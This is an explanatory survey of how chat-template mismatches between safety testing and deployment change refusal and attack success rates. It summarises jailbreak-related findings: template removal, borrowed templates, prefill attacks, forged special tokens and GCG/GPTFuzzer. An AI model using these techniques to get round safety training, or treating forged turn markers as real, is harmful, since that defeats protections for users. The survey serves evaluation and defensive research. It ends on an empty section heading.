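# Mismatched chat templates between safety evaluation and real deployment

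## What a chat template is and where it can differ

A chat template is the program or rule that turns a conversation into the sequence of tokens a language model takes as input. Tokens are the entries in a model's vocabulary, mostly words and pieces of words, each with its own number. A chatbot user sees separate messages, but the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's questions and its own earlier answers as a single string, and it predicts the next token.

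Early language models had no built-in labels for the speakers. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) recalls that the GPT-3 generation of 2020 might respond to "What is 1+1?" with another sum, because it only continued the text. People got answers by typing the words "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts. With ChatGPT in 2022, software began adding the labels. Developers now train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, and the models depend on it. Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of models, warns in its announcement *Welcome Llama 3* that the format of Meta's Llama 3 "has to be exactly reproduced for effective use".

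A safety test measures a model together with a chat template. Testers send harmful requests and count how many the model declines. If the test formats those requests differently than the product does, the same model receives different input, and the test result may not apply to the product.

### The parts of a template

*TEMPLATEFUZZ* (Shen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) divides a template into five parts. The system message, or system prompt, carries instructions from the developer or operator and usually comes first. User and assistant messages hold the conversation so far. Role tokens label text as coming from the system, the user, the assistant or a tool (a program whose output goes back to the model). Delimiters, which can be dedicated tokens or newlines, mark where a turn begins or ends. The last part is a cue that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, a model may continue the user's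 message instead of replying to it, according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ChatBug*, write a prompt with a single user message as

x = b + r₁ + m + e + b + r₂

Here + joins sequences end to end, b marks the start of a turn, r₁ is the user role, m is the message, e marks the end of the turn, and r₂ is the assistant role. A system message s, with its own role r₀, adds the turn b + r₀ + s + e at the front. Jiang and colleagues distinguish b and e from the tokens that open and close the whole sequence, which models without chat training also use.

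Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* documents ChatML, the format of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and encodes the one-word message "Hello" as seven tokens, six of which come from the template. In the formula's terms, the tokens are 100264 (b), 882 and 198 (the word "user" and a newline, together r₁), 9906 (m), 100265 (e), 100264 (b again) and 78191 (the word "assistant", r₂).

The tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer (e + b + r₂) are the post-instruction tokens. They are the same whether the request is harmless or harmful, and the model processes them after it has read the whole message.

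### One conversation in two formats

The table shows how two formats render a conversation with the system message "Answer in one sentence." and the user message "What is the capital of France?" Each rendered prompt is the exact token sequence after software applies the template. The formats are ChatML, as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models use it, and the Llama 3 format in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*.

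| Piece, in order | ChatML | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the sequence | nothing | one start-of-sequence token |
| System label | start-of-turn token, the word "system", a newline | header-opening token, the word "system", header-closing token, two newlines |
| System text | identical | identical |
| End of turn | end-of-turn token, a newline | end-of-turn token |
| User label | start-of-turn token, the word "user", a newline | header-opening token, the word "user", header-closing token, two newlines |
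| User text | identical | identical |
| End of turn | end-of-turn token, a newline | end-of-turn token |
| Cue for the answer | start-of-turn token, the word "assistant", a newline | the same kind of header, with the word "assistant" |

The two columns share only the words of the conversation and the role names. ChatML uses five structural tokens for this exchange and Llama 3 uses nine, and the newlines fall in different places.

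Formats differ just as much between closely related models. Hugging Face renders the same conversation for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built from the same base model. Mistral's format encloses each user message in a pair of instruction marks and has no label for the assistant, so the closing mark also serves as the cue and r₂ is empty. Zephyr's format labels every speaker. Meta has also changed the format between Llama versions. Llama 2 used instruction marks, Llama 3 introduced the headers shown above, and Llama 4 kept the headers but replaced the tokens that form them.

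### Special tokens and typed characters

ChatML marks the start of each turn with a special token, a vocabulary entry that the developers reserved for structure. The token is written as twelve characters, but the model receives only the number 100264. If someone types the same twelve characters into a message, they may or may not become that number, depending on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens.

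*SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens* (Willison, 2024) shows that identical text can be encoded as different tokens, using Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. By default, Hugging Face's software encodes the text of the assistant marker as one token, number 32001. With one option changed, it encodes the same text as six ordinary tokens.

If typed text can turn into special tokens, a user can forge the boundary of a turn. Microsoft advises developers to keep special-token strings out of user input. Some tokenizers prevent the forgery, such as one in PyTorch's training library that encodes every typed special token as regular text.

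An evaluator can make the opposite error. When a prompt is pasted in with all the right markers, the tokenizer may encode those markers as ordinary text, which can be detected only by checking the token IDs, not by printing the prompt. Using another model's template has a similar effect. Llama 3's vocabulary has no entry for ChatML's start-of-turn token, so its tokenizer splits that marker into several tokens.

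A role label can be a special token or ordinary text. In Phi-3-mini, the assistant label is a special token. In ChatML, "user" is the ordinary word, token number 882, and it works as a label only because it comes directly after the start-of-turn token.

### Who chooses the template

The developer first chooses a chat template when training the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), on a format called harmony, and OpenAI (2025) warns that they "will not work correctly" without it. Anyone who trains the model further can choose a different template. Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* describes a function that copies one model's template to another, and a set of bundled templates with the library's own patches for training.

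During evaluation, the tester chooses whether and how to apply the chat template. lm-evaluation-harness' *Chat Templates* explains that testers using this open-source benchmarking program have to turn the template on with a flag. Other options add a system prompt or place text after the assistant label. Two testers with the same model and questions can therefore send quite different token sequences without editing a template.

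More people are involved in serving, the stage at which the model answers real users. With a closed model, the company that runs it renders the prompt, and customers do not see the result. With an open-weight model, the operator decides how to render it. According to *OpenAI Compatible Server*, in the manual for the widely used serving program vLLM, the server uses the template that ships with the model unless the operator supplies another. Without either, every chat request fails. The shipped template may not be the developer's. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release full-size weights, which community members repackage, template included, as the smaller files people run. They counted 3,130 distinct templates in one such file format.

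Customers can also change how the template renders a single request. *Chat template kwargs*, from Featherless, a company that hosts open models, describes a request field that passes settings straight to the template, for instance to turn reasoning on or off. Operators are sometimes unsure which template is right. In *What is the correct chat template when serving gemma4?*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user reports that the template vLLM recommends for Google's Gemma 4 dropped the model's reasoning during tool calls, and that removing that template fixed the problem.

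### Kinds of mismatch

Fogel and colleagues treat a template as a function T that takes a list of messages, each with a role and a content, and returns tokens. A template mismatch is then any difference between the prompts rendered from the same messages in training, evaluation and serving. The definition concerns the output, not the template file. Most templates are small programs with conditions and loops, so two files with different code can render a short chat identically but produce different prompts once a tool is added. A single file can also produce two different prompts when someone changes a setting.

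Six kinds of mismatch recur:

- The template is missing. The model receives the bare text of the request, with no role tokens, delimiters or cue. Forgetting the flag in lm-evaluation-harness is enough.
- The template belongs to another model, as when a tester sends ChatML prompts to Llama 3.
- Somebody has added, dropped or moved the system prompt. Sometimes the template does the adding: according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), Qwen2.5's template has a default system prompt that introduces the model as Qwen, and Qwen3's has none. A test "without a system prompt" thus means different things for the two. Position varies too. Harmony puts the operator's instructions in a separate developer message, after a system message that holds dates and settings, and Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* lets developers add system instructions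 partway through a conversation.
- The reasoning setting has changed. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. To turn this off, Qwen3's template inserts an empty pair of reasoning marks at the start of the answer. Harmony writes the level of effort into the system message as a line of text.
- The layout differs slightly. Microsoft's ChatML page is itself inconsistent: its example prompts put a newline before each end-of-turn token, and its token-counting example does not. Another common slip is a doubled start-of-sequence token, which Hugging Face says can appear when a program renders the conversation to text first and tokenizes it in a separate step.
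- One side allows prefill and the other does not. A prefill is text placed at the start of the assistant's turn, which the model then continues.

Changes to the reasoning setting or to prefill support can also cause a mismatch, even when nobody has edited a template. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lowers the default effort from high, on Claude Opus 5, to medium, and removes the option of turning reasoning off. A tester who reruns an old script with a new model name gets either a different setting or an error. Anthropic used to recommend prefill for steering Claude's answers when extended thinking was off, but Classmethod's *I tried two patterns of Structured outputs with the Claude API* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models no longer supported it by April 2026. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the whole string and can always prefill, so an attack that relies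 on prefill threatens only some deployments.

A test and a product can differ from each other without either departing from the model's training, because the developer may well have trained on many system prompts and several reasoning settings. But removing every role token can take the model outside the format of its chat training.

### Measures

The refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

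ASR = (harmful answers ÷ harmful requests) × 100%

The judge is the person or tool that determines which answers count. It may be a list of refusal phrases, a second language model or a human reader.

The choice of judge can change a result as much as the choice of template. Jiang and colleagues scored the same answers twice, once by searching for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. For the open chat model Vicuna with its template removed, the phrase search gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 90.6% and Llama Guard 2 gave 40.4%. A phrase search counts every answer without one of those phrases as a success for the attacker, even if the answer is nonsense. Shen and colleagues show Llama 3 answering a harmful question with meaningless repetition when its template is removed. So a fall in the refusal rate does not necessarily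 mean an equal rise in harm, and ASRs from different judges are not directly comparable.

Claude Opus 5.5 ships with safety classifiers that can block a request, so refusals counted through Anthropic's service can come from the classifiers as well as the model, unlike refusals counted on open weights run without classifiers.

An activation is the vector of numbers, h, that a model computes at a given layer and token position. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from an activation, such as whether a request is harmful, by computing a weighted sum w·h + c and converting it to a probability. Researchers fit w and c on labelled examples. Ye and colleagues wrapped identical snippets of neutral text in different role labels and trained a probe to predict from the activations which label surrounded each token. They used the same text under every label so that the probe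 could not use the topic to distinguish them.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The clearest evidence that a template affects refusals comes from controlled experiments, in which a researcher keeps the weights and messages fixed, changes only the template, and counts refusals again. Any difference beyond random sampling variation must come from the template. These experiments do not measure how many real deployments have the same template change, and their results may not hold for other models or requests.

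In an adversarial test, the tester looks for the rendering that does the most damage. Success proves that a weakness exists and that an attacker with the same access could use it. The result is a poor estimate of the effect of an accidental mismatch, because the tester kept only the templates that worked.

In fine-tuning experiments, researchers train a model further on examples they choose, using a template they also choose. In a released model, the training template is already fixed. Researchers can teach the model to refuse in one format and test it in another to see directly whether the behaviour carries over. How far the result applies to a commercial model depends on how closely the small training run resembles the developer's much larger one.

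Measurements inside the model can locate the token positions on which refusal depends, which helps explain why changing the template has an effect. A probe reading alone is only correlational, because the activations may contain information that the model does not use to choose its answer. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information by altering the activations and checking whether the answer changes. Both methods require access to the weights, so outside researchers cannot apply them to most commercial models.

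Template files, server code and bug reports from deployed systems are the only evidence of how often mismatches happen and what kinds occur. They seldom include refusal counts, so to estimate the harm from a mismatch found this way, an evaluator has to reproduce the rendered prompt and run the controlled experiment on it.

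## Experiments that remove or replace the template

A researcher can test whether a template affects refusals by removing it and sending the same requests again. Jiang and colleagues did this in *ChatBug* (released in 2024, published at AAAI in 2025). The models they tested are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers still rerun the tests, and newer work has the same measurement problems.

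### The ChatBug experiment

Four of the eight models have public weights: Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B (7B means 7 billion parameters). The other four, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus, are closed. Each model received the 520 requests in AdvBench, a 2023 collection of plainly harmful instructions.

Jiang and colleagues sent the requests in the model's own template, with no template, and in a borrowed one, either ChatML or Vicuna's simpler format, which labels the speakers in plain text. In other tests they kept the correct template and added a prefill that agreed to the request. The prefill was a stock phrase, a phrase that named the request, or an opening written by a model without safety training.

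The table gives the open models' ASR in percent as judged by Llama Guard 2, with the ASR from the search for stock refusal phrases in parentheses.

| Prompt format | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own template | 3.7 (5.6) | 22.9 (24.0) | 0.0 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.1) |
| No template | 40.4 (90.6) | 55.6 (65.2) | 12.7 (17.1) | 50.0 (65.4) |
| ChatML | 37.9 (52.3) | 9.0 (12.9) | 3.3 (5.6) | 0.2 (1.3) |
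| Vicuna's template | (own template) | 4.6 (10.8) | 0.0 (0.2) | 1.5 (1.2) |
| Own template, stock prefill | 89.4 (98.5) | 83.8 (89.8) | 36.4 (46.0) | 84.2 (92.1) |
| Own template, prefill naming the request | 88.5 (90.4) | 53.9 (64.0) | 20.8 (32.5) | 93.5 (98.3) |
| Own template, machine-written prefill | 95.2 (98.8) | 90.4 (96.2) | 31.3 (51.0) | 94.1 (100.0) |

With 520 requests, sampling noise is at most about four percentage points either way, and most differences within a column are far larger. Llama 3 answered none of the requests harmfully with its own template and half of them harmfully with no template.

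Removing the whole template does not show which part of it mattered. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, argue that safety mechanisms tend to be anchored in the template's tokens, which would explain why refusals weaken when those tokens are removed.

Replacing the template usually did much less damage than removing it. Jiang and colleagues conclude that refusals transfer from one template to another. Llama 3 is the clearest case, because it receives the markers of both borrowed templates as ordinary text. Ordinary text showing who was speaking was apparently enough for this model to refuse.

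There are exceptions in both directions. Vicuna's ASR was ten times higher in ChatML than in its own format. Mistral became safer in both borrowed templates, and its ASR fell from 22.9% to 4.6% in Vicuna's. The share of its answers with a stock refusal phrase also rose from 76.0% to 89.2%, so the improvement was not just due to Mistral writing nonsense. Jiang and colleagues offer no explanation. A model can only improve like this if it gives some harmful answers in its own template. Llama 2 and Llama 3 had an ASR of zero in theirs, as many models do on requests as blatant as AdvBench's, so the benchmark is better at detecting damage from a mismatch than benefit.

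The damage may occur because tokenizers split markers that are missing from their vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing Vicuna with Llama 2. Vicuna's developers started from Llama 2's base model and kept its vocabulary, so both models receive ChatML's markers as the same fragments. Yet the ASR in ChatML was 37.9% for Vicuna and 3.3% for Llama 2. The difference must come from how their developers trained them for chat.

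GPT-3.5 was the only closed model that allowed the same test, because Microsoft's Azure service let customers write its entire prompt. Its ASR rose from 6.3% to 76.9% without a template and to 77.7% with Vicuna's, even though Vicuna's template had kept rates low in three open models. The Gemini and Claude services fixed the format but accepted a prefill, which raised the ASR from 2.1% to as much as 91.0% for Gemini and from 0.0% to as much as 48.1% for Claude 3 Opus. Prefills still work on open-weight models. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) used them to get harmful answers from all 50 models they tested, including large reasoning models.

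Removing the template also makes other jailbreaks more effective. GPTFuzzer is a program that repeatedly rewrites jailbreak prompts and keeps the ones that work. Against Llama 2, its prompts had an ASR of 7.3% with the correct template and 83.3% without it, as judged by Llama Guard 2. For GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request, the ASR rose from 32.9% to 51.2%. Benchmarking jailbreaks without the template may therefore greatly overstate the danger to a product that applies it.

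Jiang and colleagues also measured the effect in the model's own probabilities, which avoids the need for a judge. For 50 requests, they took a harmful answer y and computed the ratio

P(y₁ … yₙ | x′) ÷ P(y₁ … yₙ | x)

where x is the correct prompt, x′ is the prompt without control tokens, and n is the number of answer tokens, from one to ten. They report an increase by a factor of 10¹⁰. That number needs some care. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a tenfold increase at each of ten tokens is enough to produce it. And an answer that was extremely improbable can become 10¹⁰ times more probable and still be unlikely.

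### Garbled answers and the choice of judge

For Vicuna without a template, the phrase search counted about 471 of the 520 answers as successes, and Llama Guard 2 counted about 210. At least 261 answers therefore contained no stock refusal but were not harmful, according to Llama Guard 2. These answers probably include harmless replies, refusals in unusual wording, and nonsensical text, but Jiang and colleagues did not sort them further.

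The comparison between formats also depends on the judge. Removing Vicuna's template was far worse than replacing it with ChatML when measured by the phrase search (90.6% against 52.3%), but the two were almost equal when measured by Llama Guard 2 (40.4% and 37.9%).

Even if the same judge scores both sides of a comparison, its errors may not cancel out when the template changes, because a different template can produce a different kind of answer, and a judge may be good at one kind and bad at another. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) argues that any systematic bias in its judge would affect both of its conditions equally, but that argument is weak when the conditions differ in template. If Llama Guard 2 labelled every Vicuna answer correctly, the phrase search miscounted at most 6% of the non-harmful answers as successes with the model's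 own template, and at least 84% without a template.

Researchers must decide how to count garbled text, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Suppose n requests produce R refusals, H harmful answers, N harmless answers and G garbled ones. A search for refusal phrases counts every response without one as a success, so it gives an attack success rate (ASR) of roughly (H + N + G) ÷ n. A judge that assesses content gives H ÷ n, or H ÷ (n − G) if the researcher discards garbled answers first. For 100 requests with 30 refusals, 30 harmful answers and 40 garbled ones, the three rates are 70%, 30% and 50%.

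*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) takes the last approach. Human annotators label each answer as refusal, harmful compliance, non-harmful compliance or incoherent, and the rates exclude incoherent answers. Incoherent answers are difficult to detect automatically. In a pilot with 100 answers, the automatic check flagged six, none of which the annotators had labelled incoherent.

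Evaluations can also report refusal and harm separately, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) does. One of its experiments runs the base version of Olmo 3 7B, which has had no chat training, with typed speaker labels and no chat template. The WildGuard classifier labelled 62% of the model's non-refusals to unsafe prompts as harmful, so treating every non-refusal as harmful would have overstated the harm considerably. Even the 62% includes answers that only begin to comply or only repeat the request.

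A judge that scores content can err in the other direction and make a broken model look safe. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) altered the activations of a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to suppress refusal. This should have raised the attack success rate, but the rate fell from 35% to 20%. Nine of the 40 outputs were repetitive or off-topic, compared with one before the change, and the judge scored those as non-compliant. Budathoki and colleagues rightly do not count the drop as a gain in safety.

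Phrase matching agrees with human labels less often than GPT-4 does. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), three experts labelled 100 answers. Phrase matching agreed with them 62.0% of the time and marked 53.2% of the non-harmful answers as harmful. GPT-4 agreed with them 92.0% of the time and marked 4.8% of the non-harmful answers as harmful.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six newer judges on the same answers. The best, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of a set of 400 answers. All six judges identified successes less reliably on a second set that left out refusals. On that set, about a third of the answers that JailbreakBench's judge counted as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human labels. This is a concern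 for template research because removing a template produces many answers that are not refusals. Neither set consists of template-free output, so the judges' accuracy on such output remains untested.

### Newer models and the direction of the effect

Shen and colleagues reran the ChatBug tests on newer models in 2026, as a baseline for their automated template search. They also gave the models 1,140 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in the same altered formats. If a model also fails ordinary questions without its template, some of its lost refusals may reflect a general decline in performance.

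Without a template, Llama 3 8B had an ASR of 67.1%, close to the 65.4% from Jiang and colleagues' phrase search, and its MMLU accuracy fell by 30.2%. In other models, one effect was sometimes much larger than the other. Llama 2 7B had an ASR of 28.9% and lost only 1.2% of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5 7B lost 22.7% of its accuracy and had an ASR of just 5.8%. Llama 2 is the more worrying case because it answered exam questions about as well as before but refused less. The ASRs come from an improved phrase-based judge that agreed with human labels on 88.3% of a sample.

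The attack success rate (ASR) can be higher with a mismatched template than with no template. Shen and colleagues found an ASR of 12.5% for Qwen3 8B without a template, but 56.7% and 37.5% with two borrowed templates. One of the two is ChatML, and Qwen3's own format is a variety of ChatML. Either a near match can be worse than no template, or something else in the set-up differed.

Budathoki and colleagues removed the template more gradually. They sent 1,600 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours, to three small chat models with different parts of the format missing. The table shows the ASR in percent for the models before any further training, measured with HarmBench's own classifier.

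| Prompt format | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full template | 12.2 | 11.6 | 17.7 |
| No sequence or turn markers | 16.4 | 15.7 | 32.4 |
| No role labels | 22.3 | 17.8 | 48.8 |
| Typed "Instruction" and "Response" headings only | 35.4 | 17.8 | 33.9 |
| Bare request | 35.7 | 14.5 | 32.1 |

Every change raised the ASR, but the pattern differed by model. Llama 3.2's ASR rose steadily as more of the template was removed. Qwen2.5's was highest when only the role labels were missing, and lower when the model received the bare request. Gemma 2's changed little. The typed headings gave Llama 3.2 essentially no protection, although Vicuna's typed labels had kept the ASR of the larger Llama 3 8B near zero. The ChatBug results therefore do not show that any readable cue is enough to protect a model.

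Kim and colleagues found that the template can also raise the ASR. They studied requests that break off mid-sentence, which models tend to complete before they refuse. They tested two models on complete and cut-off versions of 210 harmful questions, with and without the chat template. The table gives the ASR in percent.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B, no template | Llama 3.1 8B, template | Qwen3 4B, no template | Qwen3 4B, template |
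|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 32.9 | 16.7 | 24.3 | 42.4 |
| Cut off | 57.9 | 18.2 | 32.6 | 65.5 |

The template roughly halved the rate for Llama 3.1 on complete questions and raised it by 18 points for Qwen3. With 210 questions, differences this large are very unlikely to be sampling noise.

It is less certain that the differences between templates are differences in harm. The judge, Google's Gemma 3 12B, gave each answer a harmfulness score between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues counted any score above 0 as a success, although their scoring guide describes 0.0 to 0.2 as "No harmful content". When they raised the threshold to 0.5 in a separate check, the success rate for complete questions fell from 26.4% to 13.8%, but they did not repeat the template comparison at that threshold. They observe that Qwen3 tends to reinterpret a harmful request safely instead of refusing outright. Such answers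 could easily score slightly above 0, while garbled text from the bare prompt would score 0. Some of the reversal may therefore come from the scoring.

The attack success rate (ASR) again depended heavily on the judge. Kim and colleagues had the same Llama 3.1 answers scored four ways. For complete questions, the ASR was 32.9% when judged by Gemma, 27.1% by a larger Llama model, 24.8% by human evaluators and 5.7% by OpenAI's moderation service.

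Even with these doubts, the Mistral and Qwen3 results suggest that a test without the template is not always a worst case. Mistral had a lower ASR in a foreign template than in its own, and Qwen3 may have had a lower one with no template at all. A model that refuses reliably on bare text may therefore refuse less reliably in the product, and evaluators can only know the rate in the deployed format by testing in that format.

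There is much less evidence for larger models. Shen and colleagues tested ChatBug's six variants on six models with 13 to 70 billion parameters and reported the most damaging variant for each. The average ASR was 22.3%, compared with about 43% across all twelve of their open models. Since the variants include prefill, the average for removal alone is at most 22.3%. The lower figure could be due to size or to better safety training, but the group is too mixed to tell because it contains both Llama 2 70B and the much newer Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 is also the only family in these removal experiments that can write out its reasoning before it answers, and none of the models is close to today's frontier.

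### Training against the mismatch

Jiang and colleagues also tried to fix the weakness in Vicuna, the most susceptible of their open models. They measured any loss in performance with MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation and instruction following on which Vicuna originally scored 6.28 out of 10.

The easiest repair was a system prompt telling the model to behave responsibly, with a reminder after the request. It lowered the ASR without a template from 40.4% to 16.3%, as judged by Llama Guard 2, and lowered the MT-Bench score to 6.07. The second method, SafeDecoding, uses a specially trained copy of the model to shift token probabilities towards safer answers. It lowered the ASR without a template from 90.6% to 75.4% when measured by the phrase search, but raised it from 40.4% to 55.0% when measured by Llama Guard 2. Perhaps it turned some of the nonsense into coherent answers, only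 some of which were refusals. The MT-Bench score fell to 5.93.

Adversarial training worked best. Jiang and colleagues took 60% of the AdvBench requests, put them into mismatched formats or added a prefill, and fine-tuned Vicuna to refuse each one. They kept the other 40% for testing. After five passes through the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 2.6% without a template but 33.3% in ChatML. After twenty passes, both rates were zero, and the ASR was at most 6.4% in every prefill test.

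However, the MT-Bench score fell to 6.02, which Jiang and colleagues compare to dropping from about the level of Llama 2 70B to below that of Llama 2 7B. They then tried mixing ordinary instructions into the training data. One mixture scored 6.36, slightly better than the original model, but left the ASR in ChatML at 33.3%. Two others scored 5.37 and 5.26 and did not remove the weakness either. The loss of helpfulness evidently depends a good deal on the training recipe, and none of their runs combined full helpfulness with reliable refusals. The near-zero rates also apply only to the kinds of mismatch they had trained on.

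## Experiments with layout, system prompts and reasoning settings

Many mismatches leave the role tokens in place. An evaluator may use the right template but change the spacing, omit the product's system prompt, or choose a different reasoning setting. The model still receives a format close to that of its chat training, so experiments that remove the template are a poor guide to the effects of these mismatches.

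### Layout and accuracy

Researchers first studied how layout affects accuracy, not safety. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout of prompts for tasks in which a model classifies a text or chooses an answer. Each prompt had an instruction, one or more solved examples and a new case, with labels such as "Passage:" and "Answer:". They used a set of rules to generate alternative layouts, varying the punctuation after a label, the spacing between fields, the capitalisation of labels and the numbering of answer options. The wording and order stayed the same, so all the layouts of a task had the same meaning.

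For layouts p₁ … pₙ and accuracy A, they defined

spread = maxᵢ A(pᵢ) − minᵢ A(pᵢ)

Testing every layout on every question takes a lot of compute. The program FormatSpread uses half of a fixed budget to search for the best layout and half to search for the worst, and it tests the layouts that seem most promising on more questions.

The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random layouts. A fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting, and the largest spread was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 layouts, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

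Noise alone would produce some spread between the highest and lowest of ten scores, even if layout had no effect. With 1,000 questions per task, noise could explain a few points of a typical spread but not the largest spreads. Layout could also change which model scored higher. When Llama 2 13B and 70B differed by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the lower-scoring model would lead by at least two points in another. Layouts that suited one model often did not suit another, so no single layout was neutral for comparing models.

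These experiments changed the text inside the prompt rather than the chat template's delimiters, and most of the models had no chat training. The results make it plausible that a stray newline could affect a model's behavior, but the experiments did not measure refusals.

### The dispute over scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity comes from the scoring. They tested seven chat models on six benchmarks, using twelve prompt templates per benchmark that differed in the wording of the instruction, the labels of the answer options and the way the prompt asked for an answer. They scored the results in two ways. The conventional method compares the probabilities of the answer options, or extracts an answer from the text with fixed rules. In the alternative, a second language model is given the question and the correct answer and judges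 whether the reply is right.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25%, about what guessing would give, to 90%. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points with conventional scoring and 0.5 points with the language-model judge. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more stable, raising the average rank correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the conventional scorer already accepted equivalent expressions, and accuracy varied little between templates under either method. This supports the explanation, because a rule-based scorer also gave stable results when it accepted differently written answers.

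The criticism applies to FormatSpread, which ranked answer options by probability. Sclar and colleagues also tried exact matching of the first words of the answer and found even larger spreads. But unlike Hua and colleagues, they mostly did not test chat models, which may partly explain the gap between the two sets of results.

Stable averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Human annotators marked answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for 73% of the questions overall, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On the remaining questions, correctness varied with the template, but gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. That may be acceptable for an accuracy score, but a safety evaluator also needs to know whether the product will answer a particular request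 that the model refused in the test.

A language-model judge helps less in safety research, where it usually has no correct answer to compare with. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge, a Claude Sonnet model, with twelve versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The average range across six models was 13.4 percentage points, and rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing produced a range of 10.8 points. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that changing the scorer affected estimates of unsafe behaviour more than changing the set of test prompts.

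Some sensitivity to prompt wording remains even when the answer format is fixed. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) tested seven models that read images and text and classify the input as safe or unsafe. Paraphrases that asked for the same output format accounted for 87% of the variance in scores across prompts. The inputs with the most variable scores also had the most classification errors, including when the prompt allowed only a bare label. The problem in these classifiers therefore went beyond a scorer failing to recognise differently worded answers.

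### Effects on refusals

The 2026 survey *EvalSafetyGap* concludes that the accuracy results give safety researchers "a testable concern rather than a demonstrated effect". Several experiments have since measured refusals or harmful answers directly, but most of them changed other things as well as the layout.

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five commercial and open models. Each request came in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. Claude, which was not one of the tested models, judged every answer.

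The average rates of unsafe answers changed little. Only one of 20 comparisons with the original form showed a statistically significant increase, from 7.6% to 13.5% for GPT-4o mini in Chinese. But 5% to 13% of requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the original form and an unsafe one in at least one other form. Random variation does not explain this. When Zhou and colleagues sent the original requests five times each to two of the models, at the setting that minimises randomness, no request changed from safe to unsafe.

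Gemini 2.5 Pro is the clearest example of an average that hides these changes. It gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of the original requests and to between 6.5% and 14.3% in each other form, so every reformulation looked safer. Yet 27.8% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one form. The lower rates did not come from more refusals. In Chinese, the refusal rate fell from 71.4% to 58.6% while the unsafe rate fell from 14.9% to 7.8%, so a third of the answers were neither refusals nor unsafe. The 256-token limit that Zhou and colleagues set may have cut some answers off before they became useful.

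Rewording also produced new refusals. In a parallel test, 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts went from being answered to being refused in at least one form. The harmless and harmful prompts were not matched, so the two ranges are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that rewording makes refusals less predictable for both kinds of prompt.

Refusal rates can also depend on how strictly a prompt demands an answer. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varied this strictness on harmless classification tasks and found that models tended to refuse more when the prompt left them free to respond however they liked. On a task about offensive language, Llama 3 8B refused 54.6% of the time under the loosest instructions and Llama 2 13B refused 74.3% of the time. The prompt made little difference on a task about logical relations between sentences. Evaluators often add strict format instructions to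 make answers easier to score, and on sensitive topics those instructions may lower the refusal rate.

The largest effect of layout alone comes from a model without chat training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* started the answers of the base version of Olmo 3 7B with a single word. The share of harmful answers to unsafe requests was 0.2% with one arrangement of punctuation and whitespace around the word and 42.4% with another. Chat training may make models much less sensitive to such details, so this result does not predict the effect of a misplaced newline in a released product.

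### Llama 2's safety prompt

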